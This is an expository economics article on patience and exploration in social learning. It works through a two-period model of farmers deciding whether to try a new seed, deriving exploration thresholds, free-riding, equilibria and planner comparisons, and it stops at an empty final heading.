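# Patience and Exploration in Social Learning: Forward-Looking and Myopic Agents

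## What does a myopic agent leave out when it decides whether to explore?

In economics, an agent explores when it picks an option of unknown quality over one whose payoff it already knows. Many authors call this "experimentation". For example, a firm might try an untested price, or a farmer a new seed. The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each option is an arm that pays out at some unknown rate, and the agent must use the same pulls both to earn payoffs and to learn the rates. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes the conflict as one between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that currently looks best).

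In social learning, agents can also watch what happens to their neighbours and learn from trials they did not run themselves, so what a group finds out depends on who is willing to go first. That willingness depends on how much weight each agent puts on the future. Many social-learning models set this weight to zero. Their agents are myopic, meaning that they maximise only their current payoff. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) gives the network models of Bala and Goyal (1998) and Sadler (2020) as examples. A forward-looking agent also considers how what it learns now will improve its later choices.

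### A farmer and a new seed

Suppose a farmer has grown the same crop variety for years and knows what it yields. A dealer offers a new variety that may or may not suit the farm's soil. Trying it means paying more for seed this season and risking a poor harvest if the match is bad. If it does suit the soil, the farmer can plant it every year from then on.

In Sadoulet's (2016) *Review of Theories of Learning for Adopting*, myopic farmers switch to a new seed only when its expected profit is already higher than the old one's. Forward-looking farmers may plant it at an expected loss if that loss is smaller than the discounted gain in later profit.

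Farmers face this problem in practice. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) found that among rural Indian households, imperfect knowledge of how to manage high-yielding seed was a significant barrier to adoption, which shrank as farmers gained experience. In the United States, adoption of genetically modified soybean seed rose from 2 percent in 1996 to 75 percent in 2001 and 95 percent in 2009. In *Evolution of Learning in Technology Adoption*, Ilin and Shi fitted a myopic and a forward-looking model to that history, much as Ma and Shi (2011) had done for an earlier sample of soybean growers in *A Dynamic Adoption Model with Bayesian Learning*. The forward-looking model matched farmers' choices better up to 2006. After that the two did equally well, probably because farmers had little left to learn. The forward-looking model also has one more free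 parameter, which gives it a small advantage in fit, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Explaining the difference between the two farmers takes a few concepts, starting with belief, the probability an agent gives to the risky option being good. Suppose the farmer's belief is 0.6, and a suitable seed gives a good harvest only half the time, because of weather, while an unsuitable one never does. The farmer updates this belief after a trial using Bayes' rule. Among 100 such farms, the seed suits 60, and 30 of those get a good harvest. The other 30 suitable farms get a poor one, as do all 40 unsuitable farms. A farmer with a good harvest therefore knows that the seed suits. A farmer with a poor harvest is one of 70, of whom 30 have suitable soil, so the belief drops from 0.6 to 30/70, or about 0.43.

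Myopic agents also do this updating correctly, but they have no reason to seek out evidence. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who does not know which of two demand curves is true and always charges the price that maximises expected profit on the next sale. The seller learns only as a by-product of selling, and this learning can stop. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1 both formulas give 0.5, so whether a customer buys at that price is no evidence either way, and a seller who keeps charging it will never find out which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues show that a myopic seller's prices can converge to an uninformative price like this one.

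Discounting means giving a later payoff less weight than an equal payoff now. Pure impatience is one reason to discount, but Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, put more stress on hazard, the risk that the agent won't be around to collect the reward or that the reward will be gone. A tenant farmer who could lose the lease next year has good reason to discount heavily. A farmer who discounts heavily for any reason values a trial less, because all of its benefits come later.

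A myopic agent leaves out the value of information. A trial's result is valuable only if it can change a later choice. In the formal version in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), information has no value if the action that is best now would still be best after every possible result, and it has positive value if some result that could occur would make another action better. In an example from *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), a player waits for a signal that will move the probability of one state to either 6/7 or 3/5. The same action is best at both probabilities, so the signal is worthless to that player. By the same reasoning, a player accepts a lower payoff today only when the value of the information gained is at least as large as the payoff given up.

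### Two thresholds

Manso and Pourbabaee reduce the problem to a two-period model that can be solved by hand. In each period an agent takes a safe action or a risky one. The safe action pays 0, and the risky action's payoffs are measured relative to it. The risky action pays 1 when it succeeds and −α when it fails, where α lies between 0 and 1. It is either good or bad, and this doesn't change between periods. A good risky action succeeds with probability β and a bad one never succeeds, so one success proves that the action is good, but a failure doesn't prove that it is bad. The agent starts with belief π that the risky action is good.

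The agent gives the first period a weight of 1−δ and the second a weight of δ, where δ is its patience. The ratio D = δ/(1−δ) is the relative weight of the future. The second period can stand for many later seasons, so a δ of 0.9 need not mean that the agent prefers later payoffs to earlier ones. For example, a farmer who gives each season nine-tenths the weight of the one before puts one tenth of the total weight on this season and nine tenths on all later seasons together.

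Consider a myopic agent first. The risky action succeeds with probability πβ, so its expected payoff today is

πβ − α(1 − πβ) = πβ(1+α) − α.

This beats the safe action's 0 when π is above

τ = α / (β(1+α)).

Manso and Pourbabaee define τ as the cutoff for the second and final period, when there are no later decisions for learning to improve. A myopic agent treats every period as the last, so its threshold is always τ.

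Now take a forward-looking agent with no one else to learn from, whose belief is at or below τ. If it plays safe in the first period it learns nothing, plays safe again, and gets 0 in total. If it explores, it expects a loss in the first period (or at best breaks even), and then one of two things happens. With probability πβ the action succeeds. The agent then knows that the action is good, takes it again, and expects

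K = β − α(1−β).

Otherwise the action fails, the belief falls further below τ, and the agent goes back to the safe action and gets 0. The expected total from exploring is

(1−δ)[πβ(1+α) − α] + δπβK.

Exploring is worthwhile when this is positive. Dividing by 1−δ and rearranging gives

π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK]).

The right-hand side is the lone explorer's threshold. It contains one term that τ does not, DK, which is the payoff from an action that has proved good, scaled by how much the future counts. The myopic agent leaves this term out. At δ = 0 the term vanishes and the threshold equals τ. As δ approaches 1, D grows without limit and the threshold falls towards 0, so any agent that gives the risky action some chance of being good will explore if it is patient enough. This requires K to be positive, which it is whenever τ is below 1, meaning that some belief would make the risky action worth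 taking. In Manso and Pourbabaee's paper, the same formula gives the lower cutoff in a game between two agents, the belief up to which neither explores. The two thresholds are equal because an agent who would be the only explorer gets no information from the other.

Suppose α = β = 0.5. A failure then loses half as much as a success gains, a good action succeeds half the time, and K is 0.25. The farmer above faced the same odds.

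| Patience δ | Relative weight of the future D | Exploration threshold | Expected first-period loss accepted at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.267 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.038 | 0.47 |

A little patience barely lowers the threshold. An agent who gives the second period a fifth of the total weight is close to myopic, and weighting the two periods equally lowers the threshold by only about a tenth. Most of the drop comes at high patience, because D rises slowly at first and then very fast.

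An agent with belief 0.6 sits between the myopic threshold and the threshold for δ = 0.5. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so today's expected payoff from the risky action is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05. A myopic agent considers only this payoff and plays safe. An agent with δ = 0.5 also considers the next period. With probability 0.3 it succeeds, its belief jumps to 1, and it takes the risky action again with an expected payoff of 0.25. With probability 0.7 it fails, its belief drops to 0.43, and it switches to the safe action. The second period is worth 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 on average, and the weighted total is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0125, so the agent explores. At δ = 0.9 the total rises to 0.0625. The agent is indifferent at δ = 0.4.

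The gain depends on the agent being free to quit. Suppose the agent had to repeat the risky action whatever happened the first time. After a failure, with belief 0.43, a second try has an expected payoff of about −0.18. Weighting the expected payoffs after a success and a failure by their chances gives 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.18, which is −0.05, the same as in the first period. No amount of patience would then make the trial worthwhile. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, call the benefit of being able to react to the result the option value of learning, and it puts a lone player's threshold below the myopic one in continuous-time models as well.

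### Optimal learners can still end up wrong

An agent that counts the value of information can still fail to find the better option. Rothschild's (1974) *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* brought the bandit model into economics to study a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices over an infinite horizon. Harrison and colleagues describe its question as whether a seller who behaves optimally is certain to end up with complete information about demand. Rothschild found that this is not certain in general. In bandit terms, even an optimal policy can settle on an inferior arm with positive probability.

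Suppose the agent can continue for as many periods as it likes, and each period counts δ times as much as the one before. The threshold formula stays the same, because an agent right at the threshold will give up after one more failure, while a success brings K in every later period, and those periods together weigh D times as much as the present one. With the numbers above and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.267. If an agent starts with a belief of 0.6 and only fails, its belief falls to 0.43, then 0.273, then 0.16, so it makes three attempts and then plays safe for good. A good action fails three times in a row with probability 1/8, and in those cases the agent abandons the better option forever, even though it made no mistake at any step.

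A more patient agent is less likely to give up on a good action. At δ = 0.5 the agent tries once, and gives up on a good action half the time. At δ = 0.99 it tries up to six times and gives up on a good action once in 64. The myopic agent, starting from the same belief, never tries. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove a much more general result: for a broad class of initial beliefs, the average payoff that an optimal learner loses by not knowing the truth shrinks to zero as its patience grows. The result needs that restriction on initial beliefs, because they also construct a case outside the class in which every optimal policy sticks with an inferior option forever.

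### Two ways to share the gains

An agent that explores alone keeps all the information and reward from its trials. Most real explorers have others around them, who can benefit from a trial by learning from its result or by sharing its reward. These two benefits are easy to confuse.

With information spillover, others learn from the result without running the trial themselves. The farmer's neighbour sees at harvest that the new seed did well and buys some the next year, which takes nothing from the farmer's harvest. *Diffusion as a Learning Process*, by Besley and Case, models Indian cotton growers this way, treating information about a new variety as a public good. With payoff sharing, others receive part of the payoff itself. A landlord who takes a third of the crop gains from a successful trial without planting or learning anything. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a stronger form, studied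 by Bonatti and Hörner in 2011, in which partners work on a joint project. One partner's breakthrough benefits all of them equally, but each bears the burden of their own effort alone.

Economists treat these as different kinds of externality, meaning an effect of one agent's action on another's payoff. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) distinguishes information externalities, which affect another agent's payoff by influencing what that agent does, from payoff externalities, which affect it directly.

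A myopic agent ignores spillovers when deciding whether to explore, because information is useful only later. Sadoulet notes that in Besley and Case's model, coordinating planting makes no difference when farmers give the future no weight, since coordination changes only expected future payoffs. A forward-looking farmer has a reason to wait if a neighbour may try the seed first. A landlord's share deters exploration in a different way, by leaving the farmer with less of K to offset the cost of a failed crop.

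## How does patience change the decision when someone else can see the result?

Suppose a second farmer works the land next door. Anya and Bo have similar soil, so the new seed suits both farms or neither. Both start with belief π and patience δ, and in the first period each decides whether to plant the seed without knowing the other's choice. Before the second period, each has probability q, the link probability, of seeing how the other's trial went. The payoffs are the same as for the lone explorer. A good seed succeeds on each farm independently with probability β.

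In practice, q depends on how news travels. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024), in *Experimentation in Networks*, suggest that others may learn of a farmer's success when the new crop turns up at the market, the farmer buys a new truck, or a supplier's representative tells other clients. Few people will notice the truck, but the representative may talk to everyone.

### Exploring or waiting

When the belief is above the myopic threshold τ, both farmers explore, because planting has a positive expected payoff today and a farmer who plants learns at least as much as one who waits. At or below τ, a trial has an expected loss today or at best breaks even, and Anya's best choice depends on what Bo does.

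If Bo plays safe, Anya has nothing to learn from watching Bo, so she faces the same problem as a lone explorer. She explores when π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK]), where K is the expected payoff of an action that has proved good.

If Bo explores, Anya can wait for his result. Waiting pays 0 in the first period. With probability πβ Bo's crop succeeds, and with probability q Anya sees it. She then knows that the seed suits her soil, plants it, and expects K. If she sees a failure or sees nothing, her belief is no higher than when she started, so she plays safe and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth

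δqπβK.

Anya can also explore alongside Bo. She then bears the expected first-period loss, but there are two ways for her to find out that the seed is good. Her own crop succeeds with probability πβ. If the seed is good and her own crop fails, which happens with probability π(1−β), she may still see Bo succeed, with probability qβ. Exploring is worth

(1−δ)[πβ(1+α) − α] + δπK[β + (1−β)qβ].

Subtracting the value of waiting leaves

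(1−δ)[πβ(1+α) − α] + δπβK(1 − qβ).

Anya prefers to explore when this is positive. Dividing by 1−δ and rearranging, as in the lone explorer's case, gives

π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK(1 − qβ)]).

This is the joint threshold, the belief above which both farmers explore. It differs from the lone explorer's threshold only by the factor 1 − qβ, the share of the value of Anya's trial that remains when Bo runs one too. If the seed is good, then with probability qβ Bo succeeds and Anya sees it, so her own trial tells her nothing she wouldn't have learned from his. Her trial affects what she does next only in the other 1 − qβ of cases.

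When q = 0, the factor 1 − qβ is 1 and the joint threshold equals the lone explorer's. When q = 1, the factor is 1 − β, which gives the threshold that Manso and Pourbabaee derive for two agents who always see each other's results. They also solve the game for any number of agents, where the factor is the average of (1−β)^M and M is the number of other explorers whose results an agent sees. With a single neighbour, M is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the average is (1−q) + q(1−β) = 1 − qβ.

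At these beliefs, a farmer who sees a neighbour fail plays safe in the second period, as a farmer who saw nothing would. The thresholds would therefore be the same if neighbours showed each other only their successes, which may be closer to real life. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that an agent has little reason to reveal a failure, because doing so would make the neighbours more pessimistic and less willing to explore.

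### Nobody explores, one does, or both do

An equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither farmer would gain by switching alone. The two thresholds divide beliefs into three regions.

Nobody explores at or below the lone explorer's threshold. Neither farmer would try the seed alone, and when the other farmer isn't trying it, each faces the same decision as a lone explorer.

Between the two thresholds, exactly one farmer explores. Either farmer would run a trial if the other didn't, but a second trial isn't worth running.

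Above the joint threshold, both explore, because a second trial is worth its cost even to someone who will probably see the first.

The link probability affects the joint threshold but not the lone explorer's, because a sole explorer has no neighbour's result to see. A higher link probability does help the neighbour, but the explorer gets no share of that benefit and so ignores it. Manso and Pourbabaee note that, in their model, the explorer also can't benefit indirectly by encouraging the neighbour to explore and then learning from the neighbour's results. Only a success can encourage the neighbour, and after a success the explorer has nothing left to learn.

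With α = β = 0.5, as before, the thresholds are:

| Patience δ | Lone explorer's threshold | Joint threshold, q = 0.5 | Joint threshold, q = 1 | Width of the one-explorer region, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.267 | 0.314 | 0.381 | 0.114 |
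| 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.072 | 0.034 |

### Free-riding requires patience

The thresholds in the first row are all τ because when δ is 0, D is also 0 and the term containing q drops out of the formula. A myopic agent therefore has the same threshold whether its neighbour's results are hidden, sometimes visible or always visible.

A myopic Anya sees no value in waiting for Bo's result, because the information would help her only later. She neither explores in order to learn nor holds back in order to learn from Bo. She can still benefit from him, since she will plant the seed next season if she happens to see his crop succeed.

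Patience therefore creates both a motive to explore and a motive to wait, but in this model it favours exploring overall, because a higher δ lowers both thresholds. A farmer who explores also sees the neighbour's result with probability q, so the second period is always worth more to someone who explored than to someone who waited. A higher δ puts more weight on that second-period advantage and less on the first-period loss.

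In the example, with a belief of 0.6, q = 1 and Bo exploring, waiting is worth 0.075δ to Anya and exploring is worth 0.1125δ − 0.05(1−δ). Raising her patience δ by 0.1 adds 0.0075 to the value of waiting and about 0.016 to the value of exploring. The two values are equal at δ = 4/7 (about 0.57). If Anya is more patient than that, she explores even though she is certain to see Bo's result.

Free-riding reduces the extra exploration that patience brings but cannot outweigh it. Because 1 − qβ is always positive, the joint threshold is below τ for any agent with some patience. Two forward-looking farmers who can see each other's fields are therefore at least as willing to explore as two myopic ones.

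How much of the effect of patience free-riding undoes depends heavily on β. Suppose a good seed succeeds nine times in ten, with α still at 0.5 and δ at 0.9. The myopic threshold is then 0.370 and the lone explorer's is 0.061, but with q = 1 the joint threshold is 0.245. One trial nearly settles whether the seed is good, so there is little reason to run a second. For a wide range of beliefs, one of the two farmers therefore leaves the trial to the other.

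As patience increases, the one-explorer region widens and then narrows. In the table it is widest, at about 0.114, near δ = 0.89, and it narrows after that because both thresholds approach zero. The ratio of the joint threshold to the lone explorer's keeps growing, though, and approaches 1/(1 − qβ), which is 2 when q = 1 and β = 0.5.

### Who goes first?

Take a belief of 0.6, with δ = 0.5 and q = 1. This belief lies between the two thresholds, 0.571 and 0.615. Anya's expected payoffs are:

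| | Bo explores | Bo waits |
|---|---|---|
| Anya explores | 0.03125 | 0.0125 |
| Anya waits | 0.0375 | 0 |

Bo's payoffs mirror Anya's. Anya does better to wait if Bo explores and to explore if Bo waits. There are two equilibria in which one farmer explores and the other waits. Each farmer prefers the equilibrium in which the other explores, because the farmer who waits gets three times as much as the one who explores.

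If Anya and Bo could talk beforehand, any agreement about who goes first would hold. If they agreed on Anya, she would get 0.0125, and nothing if she backed out. Bo would get 0.0375, and less if he joined in. But nothing in the model favours Anya over Bo, and each has a reason to argue that the other should go first.

Without an agreement, both farmers may wait in the hope that the other explores, or both may explore when each would have waited had they known the other would explore. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each farmer explores with a probability μ that makes the other indifferent between exploring and waiting. If Bo explores with probability μ, waiting is worth 0.0375μ to Anya and exploring is worth 0.0125 + 0.01875μ. These are equal at μ = 2/3. Both farmers then explore with probability 4/9, exactly one explores with probability 4/9, and neither explores with probability 1/9,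 although either would have run the trial if sure that the other would not.

Manso and Pourbabaee prove that between the two thresholds there is only one equilibrium of this symmetric kind, and they treat it as the main one to study. For two agents their formula becomes

μ = (1/(qβ)) × [1 − L/(DπβK)],

where L = α − πβ(1+α) is the expected first-period loss. The probability rises with patience. With the belief at 0.6 and q = 1, each farmer explores with probability 0.37 at δ = 0.45, 0.67 at δ = 0.5 and 0.91 at δ = 0.55. At δ = 0.45 there is about a 40 percent chance that nobody explores.

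The probability of exploring falls as the link improves, which can cancel the benefit of the better link. With δ = 0.5 and the belief at 0.6, both farmers explore for certain as long as q is below 2/3. At q = 0.8 each explores with probability 0.83, and at q = 1 with probability 0.67. In both cases Anya has a 2/3 chance of seeing a result from Bo, because the better link is exactly offset by his being less likely to have a result to show, and her expected payoff is 0.025. Manso and Pourbabaee prove this in general: as long as agents are randomising, a better link leaves everyone's expected payoff unchanged. In the example, the farmers gain from a better link only until q reaches 2/3.

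Anya and Bo randomise partly because each faces an all-or-nothing choice in a single period. Agents who can spread their exploration over time have another way to share it. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, agents choose continuously how much effort to put into a new technology, and see their neighbours' successes but not their effort. Each agent explores up to some cutoff time and gives up if there has been no success by then, so no one needs to randomise. Free-riding takes the form of an earlier cutoff, which they trace to two causes. Neighbours who have had time to succeed and haven't make an agent more pessimistic, and the prospect of learning from neighbours later makes the agent's own trials less valuable. Only the second can affect Anya and Bo, who make their first-period choices before there is anything to see.

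### Neighbours who are not equally patient

Manso and Pourbabaee give both agents the same patience, but the payoff comparisons also work when patience differs, and they often determine who explores. With the belief still at 0.6 and q at 1, a farmer with δ up to 0.4 doesn't explore even if the other doesn't. A farmer with δ between 0.4 and 0.57 explores only if the other doesn't, and one with a higher δ always explores. If Anya has δ = 0.5 and Bo has δ = 0.3, Anya explores because Bo won't, and Bo learns from her. If Bo instead has δ = 0.7, he explores whatever she does, so she waits. Whenever the two farmers fall in different ranges, only the more patient one explores. The standoff remains only when both are in the middle range, and then the less patient farmer may well be the one who explores.

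In the extreme case, Bo is myopic and never explores at a belief below τ. Anya can work this out, so she has no reason to wait for him and uses the lone explorer's threshold however good the link is. Bo benefits from her trial without having planned to.

### Models in which everyone is myopic

Manso and Pourbabaee contrast their agents with the myopic ones of two well-known network models. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working-paper version of their 1998 article, assume myopia so that they can study how the pattern of who observes whom affects what a society learns. With fully rational agents, that pattern would also change each agent's incentive to explore, and the two effects would be hard to separate. Assuming myopia, they write, "eliminates incentives for strategic experimentation". It also keeps the mathematics manageable because, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn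 observe, the model can then be solved as a sequence of static decisions. Sadler (2020), in *Innovation adoption and collective experimentation*, similarly gives agents "a myopic belief update rule" in an arbitrary network where information is costly to acquire.

Bala and Goyal make a second simplification besides myopia. Their agents learn from neighbours' results but draw no conclusions from neighbours' choices, even though a neighbour who keeps planting a new seed has probably seen good results. This would make no difference for Anya and Bo, because only their second-period choices could reveal anything about a result, and by then it is too late to use the information. Patience is therefore the only difference between the forward-looking and myopic agents in the two-period game.

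A new link can change what forward-looking agents do before any result has travelled along it, whereas myopic agents respond only after a result arrives and changes someone's belief. In the earlier example, with a belief of 0.6 and δ = 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 1 moves Anya and Bo from both exploring for certain to each exploring with probability two-thirds, although neither has learned anything new about the seed. Two myopic farmers would not respond to the change, because neither explores at a belief of 0.6 and both explore at 0.7, whatever q is.

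## Does patience bring exploration closer to what is best for the group?

Anya and Bo each count only their own payoffs. The best amount of exploration for the two of them together is what a planner would choose for both farmers to maximise the sum of their payoffs, with the same patience δ as theirs. As δ rises, the planner and the farmers both start exploring at lower beliefs, but the planner's threshold falls faster at first. More patience therefore at first widens the gap between what the farmers do and what would be best for them together, and narrows it only when δ is high.

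### The planner's thresholds

In the second period, the planner would make the same choices as the farmers, since nobody can use what is learned then. They also agree that both farmers should explore at beliefs above the myopic threshold τ. They can disagree only about the first period, at beliefs at or below τ.

Suppose the planner has Anya explore alone. She bears an expected first-period loss of L = α − πβ(1+α). With probability πβ her crop succeeds, and she then expects K in the second period. With probability q Bo sees the success and expects K as well. The pair's total is

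−(1−δ)L + δπβK(1 + q),

which is positive when

π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK(1+q)]).

Now suppose Bo explores too. He bears the same loss, and his trial can pay off for either farmer. It helps Bo himself unless he would have seen Anya succeed anyway, which leaves a share 1 − qβ of its value. It helps Anya when her own crop fails and she sees his succeed, which adds q(1−β). Together these make 1 + q(1−2β), so both farmers should explore when

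π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK(1 + q(1−2β))]).

Manso and Pourbabaee derive the two thresholds between which the planner wants exactly one explorer. With α = β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and q = 1, this range is 0.167 to 0.267. If a good seed succeeds nine times in ten, a second trial adds little, and the range is 0.033 to 0.183.

### What the farmers leave out

The farmers' thresholds have the same form as the planner's, but a farmer deciding whether to explore alone has 1 in place of 1 + q, and a farmer deciding whether to join in has 1 − qβ in place of 1 + q(1−2β). The differences, q and q(1−β), are the value of a trial to the neighbour. A farmer bears the whole cost of a trial but ignores this benefit, so in this model the farmers never explore more than the planner would like, and over some range of beliefs they explore less. The thresholds coincide when nobody sees a neighbour's results (q = 0) or nobody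 values the future (δ = 0).

At a belief of 0.2, with δ = 0.9 and q = 1, a trial has an expected first-period loss of 0.35, or 0.035 after weighting. Its second-period value is 0.0225 to Anya and the same to Bo. The trial would lower Anya's expected payoff by 0.0125 but raise the pair's combined payoff by 0.01, and neither farmer runs it.

At higher beliefs, the planner would have both farmers explore, but in equilibrium the second may not. With a belief of 0.6, δ = 0.5 and q = 1, the planner's choice gives a total of 0.0625. The farmers' total is 0.05 if they settle on one explorer, and their expected total is also 0.05 if each explores with probability 2/3, as in the randomised equilibrium. Manso and Pourbabaee prove that farmers who randomise never explore with a higher probability than a planner would choose for them.

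### How the gap changes with patience

The table applies these formulas to the running example, with q = 1. It compares the belief above which the planner wants a trial with the belief above which a farmer will run one.

| Patience δ | Planner wants a trial above | A farmer runs one above | Gap | Farmer's threshold ÷ planner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0.025 | 1.04 |
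| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.071 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.114 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.100 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 1.94 |

When δ is 0, information is worth nothing to the planner or to the farmers, so they agree. When δ is close to 1, both want a trial at almost any belief, so they nearly agree again. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero shows that it is largest where

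DK = (1+α) / √(1+q).

In the example, this gives D ≈ 4.24, or δ ≈ 0.81, and a gap of about 0.114. These values are calculated from Manso and Pourbabaee's formulas and do not appear in their paper. The height of the peak depends only on q and τ. It is about 17 percent of the myopic threshold when q = 1 and 10 percent when q = 0.5, whatever the values of α and β.

Very patient farmers still ignore the same share of the benefit, and the last column of the table keeps rising toward 1 + q. But the disagreement now occurs at beliefs so low that little is at stake. Just below the threshold at which a farmer would explore, the pair loses a total of δqπβK. In the example, this loss peaks at about 0.042 near δ = 0.71 and is below 0.005 at δ = 0.99.

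The same formulas give the extra patience needed to make up for the missing benefit. The planner behaves like a lone explorer whose D is 1 + q times as large. With q = 1, a farmer would need a δ of about 0.947 to explore wherever a planner with a δ of 0.9 wants a first trial.

### A patient planner and myopic farmers

A different comparison holds the planner's δ at 0.9 and varies the farmers' patience. The planner wants a trial once the belief passes 0.167, while myopic farmers wait until it passes 0.667, a gap of 0.5. The gap always narrows as the farmers become more patient. It is 0.40 when their δ is 0.5, 0.23 when it is 0.8, and 0.1 when they are as patient as the planner. The remaining 0.1 comes from the information spillover.

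The two gaps are easy to confuse because much work on exploration starts from the larger one. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) describes a literature in which agents arrive one at a time, live for one period and choose whatever looks best so far. They explore too little, so a patient principal has to encourage them to explore more. Frazier and colleagues (2014) let the principal pay for exploration and calculate how much reward a given budget can achieve. In other papers, beginning with Kremer and colleagues (2014), the principal instead controls what each agent hears about earlier results.

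In the two-period model, patient agents need smaller payments to explore. At a belief of 0.2, a myopic farmer needs a first-period payment of 0.35, which covers the full expected loss. A farmer with δ = 0.9 needs 0.125, because the prospect of using a good seed later makes up for the rest of the loss.

### When neighbours see the planting but not the harvest

Whether farmers explore too little depends on what they can see. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing between a safe and a risky action, with no fixed end. Each sees the other's choices.

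If results are public too, every equilibrium has the same number of trials as a lone player would run when the risky action is bad. A planner for the pair would act like a single player with discount factor √δ, and so would often run more trials. For example, with δ = 0.85, α = β = 0.5 and a starting belief of 0.6, the two players stop after two failures, while the planner would stop after three.

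This changes if results are private. Suppose Bo sees Anya plant the seed a second time. Her first crop may have succeeded, or she may be trying again after a failure. Bo stays more hopeful than he would if he had seen her first crop fail, so he explores for longer. Anya also gains a reason to continue, because planting again may persuade Bo to run trials she can learn from.

Renault and colleagues prove that players in equilibrium always explore at least as much when results are private as when they are public. In equilibria without randomisation, as long as no trial succeeds, the players run at least as many trials as the planner would and at most twice as many, which means between three and six in the example. Keeping results private can therefore correct under-exploration, but it can also lead the pair to explore more than the planner would. This effect can't arise in Anya and Bo's game,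 because they make their only exploratory choice at the same time.

### More than two farmers

Suppose now that many farmers share the same belief. After the first period each farmer hears the results of M others, but when choosing whether to explore they know only how likely each value of M is. If everyone else explores, a farmer joins in when

π > α / (β[(1+α) + DK · E[(1−β)^M]]),

where E means the average over the possible values of M. If the seed is good, (1−β)^M is the probability that all M contacts fail. The average replaces the two-farmer factor 1 − qβ.

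With more contacts this average is smaller, so the threshold is higher and fewer beliefs support exploration by everyone. Manso and Pourbabaee also show that the threshold depends on the spread of contacts. Suppose δ is 0.9 and α = β = 0.5. If every farmer will hear from exactly two others, the average is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.485. If each has an even chance of hearing from nobody or from four others, the mean number of contacts is still two, but the average rises to 0.53 and the threshold falls to 0.371. A farmer who may hear nothing has a strong reason to run a trial, and the third and fourth contacts add little to what the first two provide.

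They then place the farmers in a large random network, in which every pair has the same small chance of a link and each farmer has λ contacts on average. For very large populations the average becomes e^(−λβ). The planner's thresholds have limits as well. One farmer should explore when the belief exceeds

α / (β[(1+α) + DK(1+λ)]),

since a success reaches λ other people on average. Everyone should explore above

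α / (β[(1+α) + DK · e^(−λβ)(1 + λ(1−β))]).

| Average contacts λ | Everyone explores above | Planner wants everyone to explore above | Planner wants a first explorer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.349 | 0.282 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.317 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0.038 |

All figures are for δ = 0.9. With ten contacts each, forward-looking farmers need almost as much confidence before all of them explore as myopic farmers do (0.667). The first of them still explores at a confidence of 0.267 for any λ. But the planner's threshold for a first explorer falls towards zero as contacts increase, because one success is useful to more people.

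Free-riding is stronger if news is passed on, so that a farmer eventually hears from everyone they are connected to, directly or through others. With two contacts each, this raises the threshold for full exploration from 0.430 to 0.539. Once λ passes 1, a random network contains one giant cluster that holds a fixed share of the population, and Manso and Pourbabaee show that the threshold starts to rise much faster at that point when β is small. The absolute change can still be tiny. In the case they plot, where δ is 0.1 and a good action succeeds once in 500 tries, the threshold always lies between those of the lone explorer and the myopic agent, which differ by less than 0.0001.

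### What share of a large population explores?

Between the lone explorer's threshold and the one for full exploration, some farmers explore and the rest wait. Call the share of explorers κ. Each farmer hears from λκ explorers on average, and the share settles where one more trial is just worth its cost to the farmer who runs it:

L = DπβK · e^(−λκβ).

Solving for the share gives Manso and Pourbabaee's result,

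κ = (1/(λβ)) · ln(DπβK / L).

The number of explorers each farmer hears from, λκ, does not depend on λ. If farmers have twice as many contacts, half as many of them explore. At a belief of 0.4 with δ = 0.9, each farmer hears from about 1.6 explorers.

Patience raises the equilibrium share of exploration. The table compares this share with the one a planner would choose, for agents with a belief of 0.4 and five contacts each.

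| Patience δ | Share who explore | Share the planner wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 100% |

As with two farmers, the gap between the planner and the farmers widens and then closes as δ rises. At this belief, they agree on no exploration when δ is below 0.4. The gap is largest near δ = 0.8, where the planner wants most farmers to explore but none is willing to. They agree again at δ = 0.98.

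### Why extra links can make everyone worse off

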